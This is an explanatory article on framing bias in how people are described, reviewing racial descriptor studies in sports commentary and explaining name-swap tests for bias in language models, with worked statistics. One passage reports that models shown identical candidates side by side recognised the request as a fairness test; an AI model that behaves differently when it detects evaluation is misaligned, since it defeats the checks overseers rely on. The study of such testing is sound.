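# Inherited framing biases in how language models characterize individual people

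## What is a framing bias in the description of a person?

A framing bias in the description of people is a systematic tendency to credit comparable people with different qualities depending on the group they belong to. Psychologists and media researchers have long studied this bias in human speech and writing. It is now also a concern for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people use them to write references, profiles and assessments of individuals.

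In American football, the quarterback directs the attack and throws most of the passes. Suppose two quarterbacks each completed 65% of their passes last season, threw 28 touchdowns and ran for 400 yards. A profile of one calls him "a student of the game", and a profile of the other calls him "a freak athlete". Both phrases are praise, and both may be true. Perhaps the first man studies film until midnight and the second can outrun most defenders. Or perhaps both men do both, and the writer picked a different fact for each. One pair of profiles isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

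Now suppose the writer profiles 100 white and 100 Black quarterbacks with matching records, and someone tallies the descriptors, meaning the words or phrases that attribute a quality to a person. Among the white players, 60 get a mental descriptor (intelligence, judgement or effort) and 30 get a physical one (speed, strength or natural gifts). Among the Black players it is 30 and 60. Every profile is still kind and every one may still be accurate. The bias is the 30-point gap, which exists only across the whole set. In symbols, with D for a descriptor, G for the group and X for the facts about the player, there is a framing bias when

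P(D | G = a, X) ≠ P(D | G = b, X)

that is, when the chance of a given descriptor differs between groups even though the facts are the same. Most of the difficulty is in the X. If the Black quarterbacks in the sample in fact ran more often, their style of play could explain some of the gap. A factor like that, which goes with group membership and could itself account for the difference, is a confound. The figures here are made up, though Maryland Today has reported a pattern of this general kind in college basketball commentary.

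Framing here has the broad sense given in Entman's *Framing* (1993), which is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". On this account, what a writer leaves out matters as much as what goes in. The word also has a narrower sense, in which the same outcome is described in different ways. Entman recounts the best-known experiment on this, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as leaving 400 to die. The narrower sense doesn't fit "student of the game" and "freak athlete", because they are different claims.

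### Tone, qualities, truth and decisions

Readers can easily mistake a difference in tone, a false statement or an unfair decision for a difference in the qualities that a description credits to a person.

Tone is how favourable a description is. In the invented tally it is the same for both groups, so a program that scores text from negative to positive would find no difference between them. Entman criticized media researchers for a similar practice, in which coders often add up positive and negative messages and treat the total as the meaning. Tone can even favour one group while the attributed qualities favour the other. In the experiment reported in *White men can't jump* (1997), participants saw a photograph of a male basketball player, Black or white, listened to a college game and then rated him. They rated the Black players higher in athletic ability and game performance, and the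 white players higher in basketball intelligence and hustle. The performance ratings alone would suggest that any bias favoured the Black players.

The tone of a description can also improve over time while the underlying picture stays the same. Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues (2012) compared how people described ethnic and national groups across some seventy years, and found that people had mostly dropped the negative parts of the old stereotypes without replacing them with their opposites. Recent participants called African Americans loyal to family, religious and musical, but did not mention competence, which the older stereotype denied them.

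Descriptions can have a framing bias even when every statement in them is true. A fact-checker can find a false statement by comparing a single sentence about one person with the facts. But if both of our quarterbacks are fast and studious, a fact-checker would pass either profile, and might pass all 200. Entman made a similar point about journalists, who can follow the rules of objective reporting and still leave most of their audience without a balanced view. Conversely, a writer who gets facts wrong at random, for every group alike, is unreliable but has no framing bias.

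An unfair decision concerns what happens to a person, such as whether a player gets a contract. Much of the technical literature on AI uses "bias" to mean unfairness of this kind. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) calls a system biased if some accepted fairness test shows a disparity, for a protected attribute such as race or gender, between what the system predicts and what actually occurs. The test may compare error rates between groups, check whether similar individuals get similar treatment, or check whether the decision would change if only the protected attribute changed. The last of these is like the test for descriptors, except that it looks for a change in a decision rather than in a word. Unfair decisions and slanted descriptions can occur separately, as when a club unfairly rejects a player without writing about him, or a magazine prints slanted profiles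 without making any decision about the players. Experiments are needed to find out whether slanted descriptions lead to unfair decisions, since this doesn't follow from the definition.

### Why "gifted" and "hard-working" are different compliments

The choice of quality matters even if both quarterbacks come out of it well. Attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain outcomes, gives part of the reason. Its founder, Fritz Heider, observed in 1958 that people trace the result of an action to "factors within the person and factors within the environment". Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, describes how he and his colleagues added a second distinction, between causes that last and causes that fluctuate. Together these gave four standard explanations of success or failure: ability (internal and lasting), effort (internal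 and varying), task difficulty (external and lasting) and luck (external and varying). Later work added whether people can control the cause, as they can when they decide to try harder but not when they lack an aptitude for mathematics. When people put a success down to a lasting cause, they expect it to happen again, and the kind of cause they settle on also affects whether they feel pride, pity or anger.

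*Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study that presents language models with such explanations, gives the example of a woman who wins a national maths competition. Her win could be explained by months of practice, a natural gift, questions that were straightforward for someone at her level, or luck in having just studied the topics that came up. All four explanations fit the same event, but they differ considerably in how much credit they give her.

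Each description attributes the quarterback's season to something about him rather than to luck or weak opponents. But the two differ in how much control they imply, since "a student of the game" suggests work that the player chose to do and "a freak athlete" suggests something he was born with. The category of mental descriptors doesn't fit Weiner's scheme exactly, because it includes both "smart", which is closer to ability, and "hard-working", which is effort. Weiner himself came to think the original four labels were too loose. People often treat effort as a lasting trait (they call someone industrious, or lazy), and they may see ability as something that grows with learning. So a study that compares mental and physical descriptors is not necessarily comparing effort and talent, and it helps to know which words were put in each category.

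### How a compliment can imply a deficit

The rest of the answer comes from research on positive stereotypes. *True and Moral by Repetition* defines these as favourable beliefs about members of a group that imply an advantage in a particular domain, such as "African Americans are naturally athletic."

People who are complimented with a stereotype about their group often infer that the speaker also holds negative stereotypes about them. Siy and Cheryan (2016) asked 82 women to imagine a classmate recruiting volunteers for a children's hospital. In the version some of them read, he remarks that women are really nurturing; the others read the scene without the remark. The women then rated, from 1 to 7, how far he would also think them spineless, gullible, fussy and so on. The average was 3.62 with the remark and 2.34 without it. Women who read the remark also rated him as much more sexist (4.19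 against 1.50). A second study found a similar reaction among Asian Americans who imagined hearing that Asians are good at maths or hard-working.

That speaker mentioned the group, but a framing bias usually involves no such remark. The profile of the second quarterback, for example, never mentions race. The most useful evidence is therefore probably an experiment in *The innuendo effect* (Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske, 2012), in which the descriptions were entirely positive and entirely about one individual. Students imagined that their project group needed another member and that two colleagues had already met a candidate, Pat. Some students learned only that Pat had made a very positive overall impression, while others learned that Pat seemed very nice, sociable and outgoing. On a 7-point scale of suitability for the group, students rated Pat 5.26 after the vague praise and 3.96 after the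 warm praise. They had evidently noticed that nobody called Pat clever. When the group was planning a holiday instead, praise for being smart and hard-working made Pat a less welcome companion than vague praise did.

In a further study, the same researchers had new participants read descriptions that earlier participants had written, and the penalty depended on gender. For women in the work setting, descriptions written from warmth-only praise produced competence ratings of 3.78, against 5.40 for descriptions written from neutral praise. For men the figures were 4.74 and 4.57, so there was no penalty. The groups were small, with around 20 readers in each, but the result suggests that the same omission can harm some people more than others, because readers seem to fill the gap with what they already half expect.

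The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" leads some people to conclude that boys have more natural skill, because it makes boys the standard of comparison. Across two experiments with 1,593 participants, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that people who were better at picking up this sort of implication were more likely to draw that conclusion, which suggests that careless reading doesn't explain the effect.

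None of these experiments compared "freak athlete" with "student of the game". Kervyn and colleagues studied warmth and competence, and applying their result to body and mind is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one for a position that depends so heavily on judgement. An essay for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, is closer to this case. It warns that when others assume Black students are athletes, the students may take it as a sign that they are not seen as belonging in college for their academic ability.

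People are also less likely to notice bias in praise than in insults. In *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, Kay, Day and colleagues (2013) gave students a fake newspaper article claiming that science had confirmed a racial difference. When the article said Black people had superior athletic ability, 44% of readers noted some bias in it, compared with 74% when it said they had inferior intelligence. In a later experiment, readers of the athletic article believed more strongly that differences between Black and white people are natural, averaging 6.04 on a 9-point scale, compared with 5.05 for readers of an article about the seabed. The article about intelligence did not have this effect. The samples were small (52 and 154 undergraduates), although the researchers repeated the second experiment with a similar result. If the findings hold more widely, reviewers who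 check a model's output for offensive content will tend to miss positive stereotypes.

### What "inherited" claims

A language model acquires its abilities in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model predicts each next word in a very large body of text from the words before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word a little more likely. The model learns which words tend to go with "quarterback", for example, because that helps it predict, without anyone giving it a list of facts about quarterbacks. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for good results, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. According to the *International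 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

To call a model's framing bias inherited is to make three claims at once:

1. The pattern existed in the source text.
2. The model shows the pattern.
3. The pattern in the text caused the pattern in the model.

The claim about the text, the claim about the model and the claim that one caused the other each need their own evidence. Testing the first means counting descriptors in the text and accounting for confounds. Testing the second means asking the model to describe comparable people and comparing its answers. Even if the two results match, the model may not have learned the bias from that text. A model that calls Black quarterbacks explosive might have picked this up from match commentary, but also from novels, forum arguments, encyclopaedia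 entries about sprinters, or the example answers used in post-training. Broadcast commentary reaches a text model only if somebody has transcribed it. The best evidence for the causal claim would come from changing the text, training again with everything else the same, and seeing whether the model's descriptions change too.

Two papers from autumn 2026 illustrate how unsettled this question is, even for bias in general. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training and found that social biases appear very early in pretraining and stay broadly stable afterwards. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through its released stages. Its overall bias measure was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after training on example answers and 51.5% at the end of post-training. The papers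 measure bias in different ways, so they may not contradict each other. But on the second paper's figures, most of the bias in the finished model appeared after pretraining. Even a bias that appears early in pretraining can be traced, on this evidence, only to the pretraining text as a whole, of which sports commentary is at most a small part.

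## Do sports commentators credit players with different qualities by race?

A language model can inherit a framing bias only if people's words contain one. Sports commentary is a convenient place to check, because commentators describe hundreds of named people every week and anyone can look up how those people performed. Most researchers who have counted descriptors find that commentators mention speed and strength more often when describing Black players than white players. The evidence that they mention intelligence more often when describing white players is less consistent. Few of the studies account for the main confound, which is that Black and white players often play in different positions.

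### Counting remarks by hand

Most of these researchers choose a sample of games, write down every remark that describes a player, and sort the remarks into categories such as physical, mental or character, usually separating praise from criticism. They separately classify the players by race, often from photographs. In the more careful studies, a second person codes some of the same remarks to check how often the two agree.

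Rainville and McCormick studied this question in American football commentary in 1977. According to VICE Sports, they matched players of different races by their statistics, an early attempt to hold performance constant. MacLeod and Newall (2022) review this study and later ones in *Investigating racial bias within Australian rules football commentary*. The difference they report is largely one of tone, since the commentators of the 1970s showed white players more sympathy and built up their reputations, and did the reverse for Black players.

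Rada, who used the same techniques on games from the 1992 season, also found that the qualities commentators mentioned differed by race. Among 586 remarks, white players received more comments, and more favourable ones, about their mental attributes, while Black players received more comments, and more praise, about their physical attributes. All 12 expressions of sympathy went to white players and all 11 criticisms of character went to Black players, although Black players also received more praise for their actual play. Contrary to one part of the stereotype, Rada found no racial difference in whether commentators attributed success to hard work or to God-given ability. Both samples were small, as Merullo, Yeh and colleagues (2019) note in *Investigating Sports Commentator Bias within a Large Corpus of American Football Broadcasts*. Rainville and McCormick used only 16 games and Rada five.

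Later studies of college sports commentary had mostly similar results. Rada and Wulfemeyer coded 486 remarks from football and basketball broadcasts in 1998 and 1999. MacLeod and Newall report the results of that study as phi coefficients, which run from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one. Race had an association of 0.32 with physical remarks, 0.36 with criticism of a player's intellect on the field, and only 0.12 with praise of his intellect. In another sample, of 66 college basketball games from 1999, commentators tended to call Black men naturally athletic, quick and powerful, and to credit white men with effort and mental skill. Each group of men received commentary roughly in proportion to its share of the players, so measuring airtime alone would have missed this difference.

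Researchers like live commentary because the speakers have little time to choose their words and may reveal beliefs they would otherwise keep back. But the pattern also appears when people have time to think. Before the annual draft, in which National Football League (NFL) clubs choose college players, commentators make "mock drafts" that predict which club will choose each player. Across 41 mock drafts, with more than 1,300 descriptions of athletes, commentators more often described white athletes by mental traits and non-white athletes by physical ones. Commentators of any race also tended to describe athletes of their own race by mental traits and other athletes by physical ones. Andscape's *Implicit bias and the NFL draft* reports that scouts have also generally complimented Black prospects on physical traits and white prospects on mental ones.

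Newspapers are closer than live speech to the text that language models learn from. Hughey and Goss (2015, *In its focus on genetics and race global newspaper coverage of athletics*) found that newspapers between 2003 and 2014 persistently attributed the success of African American athletes to biology and that of white athletes to hard work and intelligence. They selected coverage that dealt with race, sport and genetics, so their result doesn't show how common this is in ordinary match reports.

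### Soccer, the NBA and Australian football

RunRepeat, a commercial site that reviews sports shoes, has published two of the larger hand counts. McLoughlin (2023) worked with the Professional Footballers' Association, a players' union, on the soccer study, *Racial Bias in Football Commentary (Study)*. He took a 15-minute segment from each of 80 matches in the top English, Spanish, Italian and French leagues in the 2019/20 season. The commentators spoke English and worked for British, American and Canadian outlets, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Pundits cling to football's racial tropes* (2020). The segments gave 2,073 remarks about 643 players. McLoughlin classified the players by their skin tone in the computer game Football Manager 2020, which uses a scale from 1 to 20, and counted 12 and above as darker.

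Commentators' remarks about physical qualities differed widely by players' skin tone. Strength or power came up in 4.3% of remarks about darker-skinned players and 0.7% of remarks about lighter-skinned players, and speed in 7.4% and 2.2%. Praise for intelligence differed less, making up 3.4% of remarks about darker-skinned players and 5.7% of those about lighter-skinned players. McLoughlin also reports that 63% of the criticism of players' intelligence was about darker-skinned players, but this figure is based on just 10 remarks about them and 11 about lighter-skinned players. He multiplied the 10 by 1.9 because the sample contained fewer remarks about darker-skinned players overall.

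The study includes a control category, "in-game events", for near-factual remarks such as "controlled well by Ekdal", which leave the commentator little room for opinion. If the commentators, or the people coding their remarks, simply favoured one group, this category should show it too, but the differences were small. In-game events made up 35% of the remarks about darker-skinned players and 38% of those about the others, and 71% and 73% of them, respectively, were positive. McLoughlin concludes that the two groups do similar things on the pitch, and that differences in the other categories therefore indicate bias.

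The control category is good evidence against general favouritism, but it doesn't rule out playing position as an explanation. A defender's good tackle and a winger's good sprint both count as positive in-game events, so the category could balance even if lighter- and darker-skinned players played in different positions. If darker-skinned players were more often fast wingers, commentators would have reason to mention their speed more often. McLoughlin describes no adjustment for position.

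Curcic (2024), in *Racial Bias in NBA Commentary (Analysis)*, repeated the exercise for RunRepeat with 2,085 remarks from 40 National Basketball Association (NBA) games. Commentators were 1.78 times as likely to mention athleticism when talking about darker-skinned players, and 1.37 times as likely to mention intelligence when talking about lighter-skinned ones. Factual remarks were again roughly even. But fewer than 500 of the remarks concerned lighter-skinned players, so Curcic multiplied their count by about 3.2 to make the groups equal. His finding that 77% of the criticism of intelligence went to darker-skinned players is based on ten remarks about them and, before scaling, one about a lighter-skinned player.

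In their own study, MacLeod and Newall looked at Australian rules football and found much less difference by race. They took 50 random quarters from the 2019 season and coded 1,368 remarks about 382 players, 42 of whom were non-white. Physical qualities were the subject of 48% of remarks about non-white players and 43% of those about white players, a gap that chance could easily produce. Mental qualities were the subject of 26.5% for both groups. Differences appeared only when the researchers split the categories further. Physical ability, such as pace or stamina, accounted for 41% of remarks about non-white players and 28% of those about white players. Appearance, mostly size, accounted for 7% of remarks about non-white players and 15% of those about white players.

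Height may explain both gaps. Australian commentators often call a tall player "the big fella", and they may be more likely to mention speed and agility in a shorter one. Three quarters of the non-white players in the sample were 186 cm or shorter, in a league where the average is about 188 cm. Of the remarks about cognitive ability, 9 of 20 were critical for non-white players, compared with 29 of 140 for white players. This difference is hard to interpret because the numbers are small and the researchers ran many tests without correcting for how many they ran. Only three remarks in the whole sample called a player's ability natural or instinctive, and two of them were about white players. MacLeod and Newall conclude that their evidence of racial bias is weak.

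Earlier evidence suggested that the mental half of the stereotype is less stable than the physical half. MacLeod and Newall describe two counts of English soccer commentary from the 1990s. In the first, from the 1995–96 season, commentators praised Black players more for physical characteristics and white players more for psychological ones. In the second, which covered 100 hours of the 1997–98 season, the physical difference remained but the psychological one had disappeared.

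### Six decades of American football

Merullo and colleagues built a much larger collection that a computer could analyse, instead of counting by hand. They downloaded YouTube's automatic captions for 1,455 full broadcasts of American football games, 601 professional and 854 college, from 1960 to 2019. They matched names in the captions against team rosters, which also supplied each player's position, and found 267,778 mentions of 4,668 players.

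No public list records players' race, so the researchers had to create their own labels. Five American crowd workers judged whether each of the 2,720 players with professional headshots was white or nonwhite, based on his photograph and name. All five agreed for 93% of these players. The researchers labelled the other 1,948 players themselves, using image searches. These labels reflect how a player looks to other people, which is appropriate for a study of how commentators talk about him. About two thirds of all the players were nonwhite, and most of these were Black.

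For each mention, the researchers collected the words within five places of the player's name. Much of this text described no quality of the player, only things like his position ("Smith deep in the backfield") or what he had just done ("Ogden with a huge block"). Anyone counting words also has to distinguish "a fast catch" from "he is just so fast", because only the second describes the player.

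### The confound of playing position

What players do on the field depends on their position, and most positions in American football are heavily skewed by race. Only about 5% of running backs, the players who mainly carry the ball, are white. If commentators use certain words for running backs, those words will mostly describe nonwhite players, whatever the commentators think about race.

Merullo and colleagues tried to separate the two influences with a log-linear model. In a slightly simplified form, the chance that word *w* describes player *e* is

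p(w | e) ∝ exp(β_w + γ_race,w + γ_position,w)

Here β_w is the logarithm of how common the word is in the whole collection. The two γ terms adjust it, one for the player's race and one for his position. Because the terms are added inside an exponential, each adjustment multiplies the word's expected frequency. If "tough" were one word in every 1,000, and being a quarterback doubled its frequency and being white raised it by half, the model would predict about three uses in every 1,000 words about white quarterbacks. The researchers estimated the adjustments from a million nouns and noun phrases, with a penalty that pushes poorly supported adjustments to zero.

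This did not work. The race adjustments were supposed to pick out words that commentators apply to white players more than position can explain, but the top terms for white players were "long time", "official" and "free safety". A free safety is itself a position, a defender who plays well behind the front line. The rosters probably grouped free safeties with other defensive backs, in which case the model could not adjust for the differences among them.

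A simple word count can mislead. "Strong" often appears near mentions of defensive backs, many of whom are nonwhite, so a count would make commentators seem to stress nonwhite players' strength. In many cases, they are only naming a position, the strong safety. Similarly, "big" predicts running backs because commentators talk about the "big hole" a runner goes through.

The researchers conclude that their model could not isolate race from position. Training classifiers to predict race within each position did not separate the two either. They suggest that future work compare players who differ in race but are otherwise similar, such as two quarterbacks with similar performances. There may not be enough such pairs in some positions, such as running back, where few players are white.

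Adjusting for position can also understate the effect of racial stereotypes. If coaches believe that Black players are fast and white players are clever, they may assign positions accordingly, and a comparison within positions would miss that part of the effect. MacLeod and Newall cite Australian research that found Indigenous players over-represented on the wings and flanks, where speed and agility matter most.

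### Names, praise and quarterbacks

Merullo and colleagues also ran two analyses that depend less on what players do. One compared how commentators referred to players by name. Commentators used the last name alone in 20.0% of mentions of white quarterbacks but only 7.5% of mentions of nonwhite ones. They used the first name alone in 8.3% of mentions of white quarterbacks and 18.1% of mentions of nonwhite ones. Last names alone were more common for white players at all four offensive positions the researchers examined, though for running backs the gap was only 41.2% to 35.4%. First names alone were more common for nonwhite quarterbacks and receivers, but for white running backs and tight ends. The method may account for some of these differences, because it counted a last name only if just one player in the game had it, so players with common surnames would appear mainly under their full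 names.

The other analysis looked at praise. The researchers took 121 positive and 125 negative words that are typical of online sports forums and found 49,787 passages that contained at least one. Only 12.8% of these were negative. They then ranked the positive words by how much more often each appeared near players of one race. The list for nonwhite players of all positions included "speed", "gifted", "natural", "monster", "beast" and "athletic", while the list for white players included "calm", "cool" and "smart". These lists do not control for position, and some entries are errors, because "beast mode" is the nickname of running back Marshawn Lynch.

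Quarterbacks were the only position with enough data for separate lists. The list for white quarterbacks was "cool, smart, favorite, safe, spectacular, excellent, class, fantastic, good, interesting". The list for nonwhite quarterbacks was "ability, athletic, brilliant, awareness, quiet, highest, speed, wow, excited, wonderful". Merullo and colleagues judge that these look much like the lists for all players. The physical words are all on the nonwhite list, but so are "brilliant" and "awareness", and "smart" is the only clear word for intelligence on the white list. The nonwhite share of quarterback mentions also rose steeply over the six decades, so some of the differences may come from changes over time in how commentators talk.

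An earlier study that counted descriptors by hand, for quarterbacks only, had equally mixed results. It covered 3,800 descriptors from 162 hours of college and professional games. Commentators still attributed Black quarterbacks' success to athletic skill and white quarterbacks' failures to a lack of innate ability, but many of the other stereotypes had weakened.

### Basketball players with similar records

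Position matters less in basketball, where players in all three main positions shoot, jump, pass and rebound. For *Skin in the Game*, Foy and Ray (2019) transcribed 54 games from the later rounds of the national men's college tournament between 2000 and 2010 and logged 2,659 remarks about players. The coders agreed on 88% at first and settled the rest by discussion. More than 2,000 online participants rated the players' skin tone from team photographs, on a scale from 1 (lightest) to 11 (darkest), which gave about 57 ratings per player.

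Foy and Ray then estimated how much each step towards darker skin changed the odds of a given kind of remark, first for skin tone alone and then after adjusting for the tournament round, the player's height, weight, position and playing time, and his statistics, such as points, rebounds and steals. A value of 1 means no change, and "n.s." marks results that chance could explain.

| Remarks about | Skin tone alone | After all adjustments |
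|---|---|---|
| Any physical quality | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Athleticism | 2.63 | 1.16 (n.s.) |
| Strength | 1.14 | 1.04 (n.s.) |
| Speed | 1.29 | 1.23 |
| Size or height | 1.05 (n.s.) | 1.21 |
| Jumping | 1.01 (n.s.) | 0.80 |
| Any mental quality | 1.01 (n.s.) | 1.04 (n.s.) |

Most of the apparent bias in comments on athleticism disappears after adjusting for players' builds and records. The opposite happens with size. Announcers mentioned the size of darker-skinned players more often than their measurements would predict, even though the darkest-skinned players were shorter on average than the lightest. The overall physical result holds after every adjustment. The odds increase by 14% per step, which more than doubles them over six steps. This is probably the best evidence from real broadcasts that commentators overemphasise the bodies of Black players.

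The results for mental traits are much weaker than Foy and Ray's summary of them. They say that announcers were more likely to discuss the control, coordination, cleverness and craftiness of lighter-skinned players. With all the adjustments, only control and coordination show a significant effect. The result for control rests on 16 remarks, and coordination is an odd trait to classify as mental. The calculation for cleverness failed, and nearly all of the 25 remarks about cleverness concerned players in the middle of the skin-tone range.

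In fact, the darkest-skinned players received the largest share of mental remarks, 32% against 10% for the lightest. Most of the difference came from remarks about "awareness". Foy and Ray argue that awareness means quick reactions, which people regard as instinctive, and so fits the stereotype. But one of their examples is "He really understands not only where his four teammates are", which sounds like a compliment to the player's intelligence. Their interpretation also deserves less weight than a prediction would, because they reached it after seeing an unexpected result.

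Foy and Ray found similar results when they accounted for the announcers' skin tone. In Brookings' *March Madness and college basketball's racial bias problem*, they point out that announcers typically work from prepared scripts about each player. Journalists and other media staff often write these scripts, using information from teams and interviews. So some phrases viewers hear as spontaneous may have been written in advance.

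### The same game with a different photograph

Commentators may simply be describing what they see. If Black players in a league really are faster on average, an accurate commentator will mention their speed more often. Researchers can adjust for height and points per game, but not for everything a courtside observer notices. An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the play exactly the same.

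In the *White men can't jump* experiment, everyone heard the same basketball game, but the photograph they saw of the player varied. Nothing the player did could therefore explain why the listeners' ratings followed the racial stereotype. The researchers also varied whether the man in the photograph looked athletic, but only his race reliably affected the ratings. According to Foy and Ray, who give the sample as 50 Princeton undergraduates, listeners rated the unathletic-looking Black man as more athletic than the athletic-looking white man.

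The experiment demonstrates that a belief about race can produce the whole pattern, including the difference in mental qualities, without any difference in play. It doesn't measure how much of the pattern in real broadcasts comes from such beliefs. The listeners were students rather than professional commentators, and they had only a photograph and a radio-style account, which leaves more room for a stereotype than watching the game would. The difference in mental qualities also doesn't appear in every sport. In *A Black and White Game* (2013), a study of stereotypes in baseball, participants did not rate white players significantly higher in intelligence or leadership.

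### Guessing skin tone from the words

Most of the broadcasts above are at least several years old. *Computationally investigating racial bias in NBA commentary* (Mukherjee, 2025) used 51 NBA broadcasts from 2023 to 2025. Mukherjee was a high-school student and published the paper in a journal for research by high-school students, but his method is clear enough to assess. He collected 28,756 mentions of players from YouTube captions, with the 15 words on either side of each mention, and replaced the players' names with placeholders. He used a computer to classify the players' skin tone from official headshots.

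A standard program for scoring tone gave almost the same scores to mentions of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned players. Mukherjee then trained three classifiers to predict a player's skin tone from the words alone, on a balanced set where random guessing would be right half the time. Logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, was right 60.0% of the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right 55.7% of the time, and a classifier built on the language model BERT was right 50.0% of the time. The BERT result probably reflects a problem in training, since logistic regression, the simplest method, did better than chance.

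An accuracy of 60% doesn't measure the size of a bias, so it doesn't show that any bias is slight. Most commentary is about who has the ball, so many passages may contain no clue to a player's skin tone. Suppose 20% of the passages contained a descriptor that revealed it with certainty and the other 80% contained no clue. A perfect classifier would get all of the first group and half of the second right, for 60% overall. A weak difference spread over every passage could give the same figure.

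The classifier could also have reached 60% without any bias in the commentary. Mukherjee doesn't describe adjusting for position, so words typical of centres or guards may have helped. He also doesn't mention keeping each player's passages together when splitting the data for training and testing. If the same players appeared in both parts, the classifier could have learned to recognise them from their coaches, injuries or habits. But a passage that named two players went into the data once for each of them, with nearly identical wording, which would have made the task harder.

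Mukherjee drew up a list of 100 descriptors, and 14 words differed between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned players at the usual 5% significance level. "Athletic", "fast" and "explosiveness" were associated with darker-skinned players, and "hustling", "smart" and "disciplined" with lighter-skinned ones, although "powerful" was also associated with lighter-skinned players. If he tested the whole list, chance alone would produce about five such differences. None of the 14 would pass a strict correction for 100 tests, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single word.

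### Questions to women and men in tennis

Sports journalists also treat women and men differently, though the best computational evidence concerns the topics they raise, not the qualities they attribute to players. Fu, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2016), in *Tie-breaker*, collected 81,906 questions and comments from journalists at 6,467 post-match tennis interviews between 2000 and 2015. They trained a simple language model on live text commentary from equal numbers of men's and women's matches, then used it to score how much each question differed from that commentary. "What about your serve, Rafa?" scores low, and "Who designed your clothes today?" scores high. Questions to men were closer to the language of the game. This held when each player counted equally, so a few often-interviewed stars don't explain it, and the gap was larger for unusual questions. The transcripts do not identify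 the journalists, so different reporters may have covered the men's and women's matches. Fu and colleagues also cite a conflicting result from a hand count of online basketball articles, in which writers described the appearance and personal lives of male players more often than those of female players.

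## How is framing bias measured in text that a model writes?

The standard method is the name-swap test, in which researchers give a model the same facts about a person under names associated with different groups and compare the answers. They can do this because they choose the facts the model receives and can ask for as many descriptions as they like, whereas nobody can replay a football season with different men in the same positions. The basketball experiment with the changed photograph follows the same logic as the name-swap test.

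Economists tested employers for bias by varying applicants' names long before anyone used the method on models. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Names such as Emily and Greg drew 50% more callbacks than names such as Lakisha and Jamal. Eloundou and her colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to ChatGPT, but they varied the user's name rather than the name of a person the chatbot was describing.

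### The steps of a name-swap test

The tester begins by fixing the facts. For a scouting report on a quarterback, a fact sheet might give his passing and running statistics, plus a line about film study and a sprint time, so that the model has grounds for praising either his mind or his body. The tester then has to pair every name with every fact sheet. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this for job applications, loan applications and emergency-room cases, using 40 names and 12 profiles in each field. In one side experiment, where the name groups appeared on different applications, Black-associated names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. On shared applications, the gap was 0.01.

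Next, the tester changes only the name. It is better to show the model one person at a time, because it may recognize a side-by-side comparison as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented four identical candidates side by side, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterward what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of their answers.

The tester then collects many reports for each name, because a model normally picks each word partly at random, and two reports on the same man under the same name will differ. The wording of the request can also affect the result. Eloundou and colleagues found that when a user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, the mix of answers depended on the user's name. When they changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names disappeared.

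The amount of randomness can change the result too. In *Position* (2026), a Mistral model had to decide whether Philippe or Elena was the top manager, given a hint that favoured Elena. With little randomness, it chose Elena in 50% of tries and Philippe in 26%. With more randomness, it chose Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against eliminating the randomness in a model's answers to get cleaner data. For example, a model might mention decision-making in 55% of reports under one name and 45% under another. If it always gave its most likely answer, it might mention decision-making in every report under the first name and in none under the second.

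Finally, the tester codes the reports, marking which descriptors each one contains, and compares the groups.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 scouting reports under white-associated names and 1,000 under Black-associated names, all based on the same statistics. Decision-making comes up in 320 of the first set and 230 of the second. (These numbers are invented.) The difference is 32% − 23% = 9 percentage points.

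A second run would give a slightly different figure. The standard error estimates how much the difference would typically vary between runs:

SE = √(0.32 × 0.68 / 1,000 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the difference, so it runs from about 5 to 13 points, well above zero.

Researchers often also report an odds ratio. The odds of a mention are 320 to 680 in the first set, or 0.47, and 230 to 770 in the second, or 0.30. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.6. This is larger than the ratio of the probabilities, 32% to 23%, which is only 1.4. The odds ratio is useful for comparing common descriptors with rare ones. A fall from 32% to 23% and a fall from 10% to 1% are both 9 points, but the second has an odds ratio of 11.

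If a test finds no gap, it helps to know whether it could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting gaps of known size in their data. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero, so they could have missed a real bias of that size.

### Reports that share a name or a fact sheet

The interval of 5 to 13 points assumes that the 2,000 reports are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. Suppose the tester used 20 names per group and collected 50 reports for each name. If one name resembles a famous passer's, all 50 of its reports may lean towards decision-making. They are then closer to one piece of evidence about that name than to 50 pieces about the group.

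Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of reports per name and ρ is the correlation between reports that share a name. The variance grows by this factor, and the width of the interval by its square root. For the invented data, the result depends heavily on ρ:

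| Correlation within a name (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent independent reports per group | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 to 13 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 290 | 2 to 16 |
| 0.27 | 14.2 | 70 | −6 to 24 |

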